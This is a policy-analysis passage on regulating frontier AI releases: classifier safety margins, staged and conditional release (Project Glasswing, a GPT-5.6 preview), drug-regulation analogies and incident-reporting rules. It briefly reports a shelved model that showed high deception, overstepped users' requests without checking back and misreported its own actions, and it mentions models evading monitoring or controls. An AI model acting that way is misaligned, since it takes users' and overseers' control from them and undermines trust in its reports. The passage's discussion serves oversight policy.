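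California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Unless readers of the frameworks penalize vagueness, the fines give developers a reason to promise "appropriate" testing rather than testing with a 50-million-token budget, because a company can hardly break the vaguer promise.

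A report published on release day may also contain mistakes that nobody has found yet. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's scores on a medical benchmark because it had configured the tests wrongly. This error was probably harmless, but the same kind of mistake in a hacking test could change a decision. California requires a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a model. The developer does not have to publish a new report when an outsider publishes a better scaffold, because the model itself has not changed.

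The Illinois audits should help show whether companies follow what they have published. An annual auditor can look at the records of several launches and see, for example, whether testers regularly ran out of time. But the auditor may arrive many months after a launch, so the audits are more useful for checking a company's habits than for stopping any one release.

### The margin in Fable 5's safeguards

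A developer can also build a safety margin into its safeguards. Anthropic did this with the classifiers on Fable 5, which sort cybersecurity requests into roughly three groups. The system allows clearly harmless requests and blocks clearly harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits. It also blocks ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender.

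Anthropic then set the classifiers to block more requests, including many that it knew were probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. When a classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

The margin moves the classifier's line away from the harmful requests, so fewer of them slip through when the classifier makes mistakes near the line. It also makes weak jailbreaks less harmful, because a prompt that gets slightly past the classifier may only unblock something that was never dangerous. Anthropic interprets the Amazon bypass this way.

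A larger margin blocks many more harmless requests, because they vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a million requests about cybersecurity include 1,000 harmful ones. With a small margin, the classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. With a large margin, it blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The large margin therefore stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks about 80,000 more harmless ones.

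| | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 99,900 |

In this invented example, the larger margin stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks 79,920 more harmless ones, or about 2,000 for each harmful request stopped. That is justified if a single harmful request that gets through could shut down a hospital, but not if the worst outcome is a defaced website.

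Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that users would find the blocks frustrating, but it does not give the real figures. The 99% success rate of the classifier it added after the Amazon report is for one technique that Anthropic had already seen. That rate is evidence of a good repair, but it doesn't measure how well the margin protects against unreported techniques.

A rule that required such margins should also make developers report both error rates. If a regulator asked only how many harmful requests got through, the easiest way to comply would be to block nearly everything, and security staff who defend networks would lose the most. Unlike margins in capability tests, margins in safeguards can still be useful to adjust after release, at least while the model runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic could tighten Fable 5's classifiers within weeks, but by the time a capability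 margin turns out to be too small, it has already led to the wrong decision.

### Two companies that held back

Rules on pre-release testing are worth little if test results never change what a company does. At OpenAI, they appear to have changed a release decision. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and the other about reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor':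 OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

The process went better with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had voluntarily delayed the model. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety policy, which required stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI released the model two days later, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. This is roughly how the six steps are meant to work, although OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the process and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

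Press reports differ on what Anthropic announced on 30 November. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) likewise says that the first stage of training moved from November to January. But *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a public release.

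The confusion probably arose because Dario Amodei's essay covers several decisions. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them, and had limited the internal use of one model while it continued testing. These two decisions are much closer to a pre-release duty than the training delay, which Amodei says was not a response to any specific incident or concern.

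The OpenAI and Anthropic decisions weaken the claim that no company could ever delay a launch. They also suggest that tests can find problems serious enough to stop a launch, even one only weeks away. But they are poor evidence about what a legal duty would achieve. Both companies cited their own standards to explain their decisions, and a less cautious company might have gone ahead after seeing the same results. California also already required both companies to follow their published frameworks, and both had committed to the EU Code. Outsiders can't tell how much this influenced their decisions.

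Publicity may also have influenced these decisions. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its stock market debut, in an essay calling for new laws. A delay costs a company money, but it can also win the trust of customers and regulators, so these decisions do not show how a company would behave without public scrutiny.

Anthropic's record is also a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. Its original safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with a substantially different version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company mainly cited a collective action problem: risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Anthropic did slow down later that year, so the argument was perhaps less decisive than it sounded.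 It is still a good argument for a legal duty, because that would apply to competitors too.

Neither case shows much about dangerous abilities discovered after release. The companies held these models back because of what they found in testing. If the tests had missed a dangerous ability, the companies would have released the model on schedule.

### Letting outsiders in

Outside testers usually get a model for a few weeks before launch and see little else. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given such access to METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, and limits on the pace of development.

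Embedded evaluators could fix some of the weaknesses described earlier. They can see how many tokens the company's testers used, whether staff had better scaffolds than those used in the official tests, and whether anyone on the safety team objected to a launch. They could also investigate whether training has merely taught a model to evade monitoring, which METR says a traditional evaluation cannot establish. When a company's staff discover a new capability after release, an embedded evaluator may hear about it long before a regulator.

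However, evaluators inside the company are no better than its staff at guessing what millions of outsiders will try. While the arrangement is voluntary, they also depend on the company's goodwill, because it can presumably ask them to leave. Amodei wants a law that requires government agencies, or organisations they license, to test models. Licensing would help keep evaluators independent, since a company could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier, unlicensed one.

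The US government has so far preferred a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

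- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

This structure is sensible and addresses a gap. Stelling and colleagues had found that seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Since the first layer continues during deployment, it could also detect capabilities that emerge after release. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

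The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

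Six fierce competitors have at least publicly agreed to the same structure, and missing a deadline would be embarrassing. According to the accord, governments may eventually turn the measures into law. If they do, they will need to settle what the accord leaves to each company, above all how good the controls must be. An auditor can confirm that a company meets its own minimum standard even if that standard has no margin for what its testers missed.

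## Staged and conditional release

In a staged release, a developer opens a model to successively larger groups of users and watches what they do with it, to look for what its testers missed. In a conditional release, the permission or commitment to release holds only while the developer meets stated conditions. Both let a developer or regulator postpone part of the release decision until there is better evidence.

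### What a stage has to settle

A staged release produces evidence only if someone decides beforehand who gets access, what to measure, and which results would start the next stage or end the current one. For example, a company might give a new model to 50 security firms for 60 days and log every request and every jailbreak the firms report. It would release the model to the public if nobody found a universal jailbreak in the last 30 days, and withdraw it if anyone used it to break into a system without permission. A company that sets these criteria after seeing the logs can nearly always find a reason to go ahead.

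Without logs, a developer learns only what users choose to report, and people who misuse a model don't report it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days. It said it needed the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks that span many requests.

How binding a stage is also matters. A company can abandon a voluntary stage as soon as a competitor launches. A published commitment is harder to break, and under California's SB 53 a large developer can be fined for breaking one in its safety framework, though probably not one in a blog post. A legal condition binds the company until the authority that imposed it lifts it. The recent American previews have mixed these forms, sometimes within a few weeks.

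### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first well-known staged release of a language model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller version, because it worried that people would mass-produce fake text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the work OpenAI and its research partners did between releases, including tests of how credible readers found the text and how well software could detect it.

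OpenAI staged GPT-2's release voluntarily and had no fixed test for moving to the next stage. Outsiders also limited what the delay could achieve, because two computer scientists from Brown University released their own replica of the full model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the original. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so the lack of misuse is little evidence that staging works for dangerous models.

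On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it would not put the model on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and up to $100 million in usage credits.

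Anthropic published an update on 22 May, well within its deadline. By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). The results there show where the work piled up:

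| Stage of the work on open-source flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched by 22 May | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without a full check. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

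Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic's answer is that it was still early in the 90 days that security researchers usually allow before they publish a flaw. The timing explains much of the low number of patches, and publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But Schneier is right that outsiders had little to check. ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* had made a similar point at the launch, noting that restricted access ruled out independent benchmarks. Outsiders could check more once AISI and some academic benchmark projects tested the model. Partners had also signed confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic relaxed a month later, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing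 partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

Anthropic already knew that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, so the preview probably taught it more about the world than about its model. It learned that finding flaws was no longer the hard part, and that a few weeks' head start would leave most of the known flaws in open-source software unpatched, which no laboratory test could have measured.

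### One model with two sets of users

Anthropic had said that it would release models of this class to everyone once it had much stronger safeguards. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the kind of safeguards needed. A week after the expansion, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and said the model's safeguards were robust enough for general release.

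The two statements may be compatible, since final test results could have arrived that week. Anthropic could also point out that a long search before launch had found no universal jailbreak. But it had never published a numerical threshold for the safeguards, so nobody outside the company could tell whether they had passed a test or Anthropic had decided they were good enough. A commitment has this weakness when only the company can interpret its condition.

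Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, in which classifiers pass risky requests to a weaker model, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the safeguards against hacking lifted. This was a new kind of staged release because Anthropic staged particular capabilities rather than the whole model. Early data showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the fallback, so most users got the benefits of the stronger model immediately. The drawback is that the staging depends on the classifiers, and anyone who gets past them can use the restricted capabilities through the public version.

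The split survived the government's suspension of both models three days after launch, but its legal status changed. Government approval became a legal condition of release, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after receiving it on 26 June, while export controls were still in force. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that a letter from the commerce secretary at the time recorded Anthropic's agreement to address security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity. It is unclear whether the government could enforce these terms or only impose new controls if Anthropic ignored them.

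Glasswing did not end in a general release of the unrestricted model. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they could not prompt the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because it lets a malicious user steer the model. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members from the temporary preview into the "Specialized Access" tier of a permanent programme for security professionals. For capabilities that will stay dangerous, permanent graded access seems more sensible than a scheduled full release.

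### The GPT-5.6 preview

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to give its next model to a short list of partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology.

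The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected that the government would have to approve each customer. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, writing that it had told the government about the partners' participation. It also objected to making such a process the long-term default.

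According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wanted to test whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether ordinary users could still work without needless blocks and delays. Twenty carefully chosen companies can answer the second question quite well. They are much less useful for finding misuse, because they have contracts to lose and no reason to attack the safeguards. OpenAI relied on hired testers to look for misuse, and they had started on 3 June.

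The public release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. By then, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had done further tests, and OpenAI had kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

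The official was formally right, since the executive order of 2 June does not authorise mandatory preclearance. But after the Fable 5 suspension, OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as optional. A stage like this has the disadvantages of a legal condition without its protections. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no deadline by which the government had to decide, and it could not appeal because officially there was no decision.

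It is unclear what the preview revealed. The summaries in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and in the July version give the same ratings for dangerous capabilities. The July summary adds that the safeguards on hacking block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that users can easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable one. Feedback from partners may have prompted the retry option, but OpenAI doesn't attribute any of its six main findings to them. Some or all of AISI's universal jailbreaks may predate the preview, since the July card gives no dates for its rounds of testing. If a government asks for a preview, it should also ask for a short public account of what changed because of it, so that people can tell whether the preview was useful or just delayed the release by two weeks.

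### How much use it takes to find a rare flaw

Suppose that a flaw surfaces on average once in every 10 million hours of use, and that each hour is equally likely to reveal it. The probability that t hours of use reveal it at least once is

P = 1 − e^(−t / 10,000,000)

A preview of 1 million hours gives t / 10,000,000 = 0.1, so P = 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. A preview of 30 million hours gives P = 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, consistent with the rule of three.

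A million hours is a generous estimate of the use a small preview would get. Twenty companies, each with 500 people using the model for eight hours a day, would reach about 1.04 million hours in 13 days. If 100 million people each use a popular product for 20 minutes on launch day, the total is more than 33 million hours, and the flaw will very probably surface within a day. This may partly explain why some of the problems described earlier came to light within days of a launch, even after weeks of testing.

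A small preview can make up for its size only if its participants find flaws faster than ordinary users do. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw in 1 million hours, they would have to trigger it 30 times as often as ordinary users. Skilled attackers could plausibly do that for jailbreaks, since most users never try one. It is much less plausible for harms that depend on who the user is. If a model gives harmful advice mainly to distressed teenagers, a preview for security firms would probably miss it, however long it ran.

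A model may also have many rare flaws rather than one. If it has 100 independent flaws that each surface once in 10 million hours, the small preview will find nine or ten of them on average. A developer that fixes those can truthfully report that it corrected everything the preview found, even though about 90 flaws remain. The rate at which new flaws were appearing when the preview ended is a better measure, because if it had not fallen, there are probably many more.

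The decision to move to the next stage of release should depend on how much people have searched for harmful capabilities, and who those people were, rather than on how much time has passed. Two weeks without a serious incident is weak evidence of safety if the users were 20 well-behaved companies, but would be rather strong evidence if they were 200 paid attackers.

### How long a head start should last

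A preview can give defenders time to prepare, as in Glasswing, as well as help find flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice mathematically as a three-player game. A laboratory moves first and chooses the number of weeks, W, during which only the defender has the new model. W = 0 is an immediate public release. The laboratory can also impose an embargo, in which nobody gets the model.

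The defender and an attacker then race over one or more software flaws. The defender has to discover a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and customers then take time to install it. The attacker only has to discover the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with probability κ, which depends on the AI model the player is using, so a step takes 1/κ weeks on average.

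Their estimates for two of Anthropic's models show why the window matters. With Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's two steps have weekly success rates of 0.22 and 0.14, so an exploit takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks. With Mythos Preview the rates are 0.31 and 0.26, and the exploit takes about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation for the defender, with one week added for shipping, gives these averages for a single flaw:

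| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving the better model to attackers and defenders at the same time speeds up both, but it increases the attackers' lead because they have fewer steps. Defenders finish first only if they get the model early. Even then, systems stay vulnerable until they install the patch. Landolt and colleagues take from industry data that companies need about 63 days, or nine weekly rounds, to fix a flaw, so they assume that about 11% of the affected systems install the patch each week.

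The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus the cost of delay:

U = u − c × W

Here u is the defender's welfare, which falls with every attack, and c is the laboratory's loss from each week of delay. One unit is the damage from exploiting one completely unpatched flaw for a week. With two flaws and c set at 0.05, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, this window raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, while the laboratory loses 1.2 units.

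The 168-day figure is much weaker than it looks. Five simulated experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from benchmark results and system cards, and nobody measured them in real attacks. There was also no data on the cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues picked a value within the range where a limited window is best. With one flaw instead of two, the best window falls to about 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues say that the calibration identifies a strategy and not a precise duration.

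The case for some preview is stronger. Some preview was the best choice in 80 to 95% of their simulations for each step between successive models, and that result depends mainly on defenders having more steps to complete, which is surely true. But their game has only one defender, who always gets access, and no rival laboratory that could release an equally capable model during the window. It also leaves out safeguards such as classifiers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 just 63 days after it announced Glasswing, far short of 168, but it launched the model with classifiers.

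Landolt and colleagues also point out that a laboratory may prefer a shorter window than is best for society, because it weighs its own costs of delay. That is a good argument for a legal minimum where the danger is clear, but copying the number of weeks from this model into a statute would be a poor idea.

### What drug regulators can require after approval

Medicine has had conditional release for decades. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, such as tumour shrinkage, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that this trial be under way before approval. The company must report its progress about every six months, and if it delays the trial or the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw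 the approval by a faster procedure than usual. For any prescription drug, the FDA can order new safety studies, stronger warnings and limits on who may prescribe it. The EU's conditional authorisations must be renewed every year.

Regulators use these powers often because trials miss many safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of almost 12 years and found new safety events for 71 of them (32%). Most were serious new warnings, and only three drugs left the market for safety reasons. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Drugs with accelerated approval had events at more than twice the rate of others, though they also tend to treat sicker patients.

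Even a regulator with evidence from controlled trials on people, which is far more than any AI tester has, learns something important after approval about nearly a third of the products it approves. Late discovery is normal for complicated products, and regulators usually respond by changing the terms of use rather than banning the product. For AI, the most useful feature of conditional approval is that the duty to keep looking for problems has a deadline and a penalty. A law could let a developer release a model on condition that it repeats its hacking tests after 90 days with the best scaffolds then available, and could suspend the permission if it does not.

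Drugs and AI models differ in several ways that limit the comparison. A drug does not change after approval, but a new scaffold can make a model behave in ways its tests never covered. People deliberately attack AI models from the first day, while hardly anyone studies a new drug to find ways of hurting strangers with it, so a low rate of accidental harm is weak evidence about misuse. A warning that arrives after 4.2 years is useful for a drug that doctors will prescribe for 20, but by then most users will have moved on from a given AI model. A regulator can also stop further sales of a drug, but no one can stop the spread of a model that anyone can copy.

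### The stage that nobody can reverse

Publishing a model's weights differs from every other stage of release because the company can't undo it. When a company finds a problem in a hosted model, it can add a classifier, ban an account or close the service. With an open-weight model, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but those who want the dangerous version will keep their copies and can train away its refusals. Evidence that arrives after the release can help with the next model and with society's defences, but not with the model already released.

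Before releasing a model, a developer can simulate what attackers will do with it afterwards. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-resourced attacker might. The result was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below the "High" danger threshold in its safety policy. The fine-tuned version was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models and did not substantially extend what open models could do.

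This is the right kind of test for an open release, because it doesn't depend on safeguards that a user can remove. OpenAI then published the weights, which was probably reasonable. But the study measured the worst case using mid-2025 methods. An open model stays available while scaffolds improve and computation gets cheaper, so the safety margin has to cover years of enhancements that nobody can undo. Comparing a model with existing open models also has the same moving-baseline problem as Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

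Rule-makers could require developers to offer a model through a hosted service, where access can be withdrawn, before publishing its weights. During this stage, which might last three months, the developer would fix the problems users found and repeat the worst-case fine-tuning with the latest methods. The cost of hosting is a burden for universities and small companies, but a commercial hosting company could do it for them. Models far below the frontier would not need this stage, since attackers already have better ones.

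Open models also limit how long a staged release of a closed model can protect people. If an open model catches up after five months, the last weeks of a six-month preview offer no protection. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and two months later AISI's trends report put the gap at four to eight months. These estimates are about a year old and rest on general benchmarks, so the gap in advanced hacking could be quite different. In June 2026 Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

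### Who gets in early

Critics can fairly say that staging gives the best tools to those who need them least. Glasswing's launch partners include several of the richest companies in the world. They could secure their products months before smaller competitors, and the security companies among them could build new products on a model their rivals were not allowed to use. By June, about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

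Giving large companies access first is partly justified because everyone else uses their software too. A flaw in a major operating system endangers both hospitals and corner shops, and Anthropic estimated that for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If only 50 organisations can have a model at first, the maintainers of the most widely used code are a good choice. Organisations without early access are not much worse off during that period than they were before, provided that attackers don't have the model either.

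Organisations outside the preview are worse off in two ways, though. Each patch an insider ships gives attackers a clue to the flaw, which exposes organisations that are slow to install updates. And when the preview ends, outsiders face stronger attackers with software they have had no chance to check. Opening access to scanning tools, as Anthropic did in August, addresses much of this, because a small company can get a list of flaws in its software without getting a model that could be used to attack others. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These measures came four months after Glasswing began, and a better-designed preview would have included them much earlier.

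A related objection is that staging favours established AI companies, which can afford to wait. A start-up with six months of cash might not survive a 24-week delay. Limiting the duty to models above a high capability threshold would spare most start-ups. A small company that had built a dangerous model would still have to wait, but it is hard to see why being short of money should exempt it.

The objection to limited previews is strongest when officials choose the customers. A government that approves companies one at a time can reward its friends, even if it does not intend to, and a company left off a secret list cannot find out why. Published entry criteria, a time limit on each decision and a few places reserved for independent researchers would reduce this risk with little added burden. The researchers would also make the preview more informative, since they have more reason than paying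 customers to look for problems and report them publicly.

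## Monitoring, reporting and withdrawal after release

People keep discovering things about a model for as long as they use it, however carefully the developer staged its release. Some laws therefore impose continuing duties to monitor how people use the model, retest it, report incidents, correct faults and, in the worst case, withdraw it. The EU has the fullest set of such rules but has not yet used the strictest of them. The United States has no general law on recalling an AI model, yet in June 2026 its government forced Fable 5 off the market just over a day after Amazon's chief executive raised a jailbreak with officials.

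### Watching a model and testing it again

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what signatories must do once a model with systemic risk is on the EU market. Together with the AI Act itself, the Code gives five kinds of duty:

| Duty | What triggers it | Who acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch how people use the model | Release | Developer | Continuously |
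| Test it again | Points the developer sets in advance, such as a date, a rise in token budgets or access to new tools | Developer | At those points; for its most capable models, an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Report serious incidents | The developer learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it | Developer, to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
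| Correct the model | The risk is no longer acceptable, or an official evaluation raises serious concern | Developer, at the Commission's request if necessary | No fixed deadline |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall it | The Commission considers this necessary and appropriate | Commission requests, developer carries it out | No fixed deadline |

Monitoring can include collecting complaints from users, paying people who report flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories should also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. Such access is probably the most useful of these measures for finding hidden capabilities, because outside researchers can try new scaffolds without having to work around refusals. Developers of open-weight models have to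 rely mostly on public sources, since they cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the repeated evaluations as "light-touch". That is sensible for a check that a developer runs often, but quick automated tests are the most likely to miss capabilities that a test with a large token budget would find. The six-month limit is also long for this industry. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had published a system card for its successor, Fable 5.1, by September, about three months before a first six-monthly report on Fable 5 would have been due. If new capabilities appear at random times, a developer that tests every six months will find them, on average, three months after they appear.

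Tests triggered by events would be faster. For example, when somebody publishes a scaffold that beats the developer's own result on a dangerous task, a rule could give the developer 30 days to repeat its tests with that scaffold. Signatories can already choose such a trigger, but they can also choose weaker ones.

### How fast developers must report an incident

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for this that depend on the harm, while the American state laws set a single main deadline for all the incidents they cover.

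| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
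| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

New York's three-day deadline for reporting an incident is a fifth of California's 15 days. A jailbreak can spread online in an afternoon, so 15 days is a long time to wait, but developers rarely understand an incident within three days, and a report filed that quickly may contain little more than the fact that an incident occurred. The Code addresses this by asking for a short first report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. This approach seems better than a single report that is either late or hasty.

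When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. Under the Code, it starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, so a developer cannot wait for proof. But a company that does not investigate a complaint may never form a suspicion. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, which gives companies some leeway.

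The European Commission has tried to reassure providers that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company's lawyers may still worry that a report will be used against it in a lawsuit. The Commission also expects providers to keep records before anything goes wrong, because evidence of what led to an incident is easily lost or overwritten.

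### Capabilities that have harmed nobody

A developer usually does not have to file an incident report if it discovers six months after release that its model can do something dangerous and nobody has yet used the model that way.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the only exception to the need for harm, so a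 developer does not have to report finding that a model is much better at designing pathogens than expected.

New York's RAISE Act was broader before amendments brought it close to California's law. The earlier version also covered events such as unauthorised use of a model or a critical failure of its controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The EU Code also requires a signatory to update its report to the AI Office, even if no one has been harmed, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds, for example because of a newly discovered ability. This is the right test for a late discovery because it depends on whether the new information would have changed the release decision. However, the developer is the first to judge whether its justification still holds, and the Code requires only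 that it finish the update within a reasonable time. Developers of smaller models, which the Commission has not designated, have no such duty.

A reporting rule could cover only findings that take a model past a danger threshold or use up its safety margin. A duty to report every surprising capability would overwhelm a regulator with a small staff, because users discover new abilities in a popular model every day, most of them harmless. The rule could also keep technical details confidential, since a report that described an unfixed jailbreak in detail would be dangerous if it leaked.

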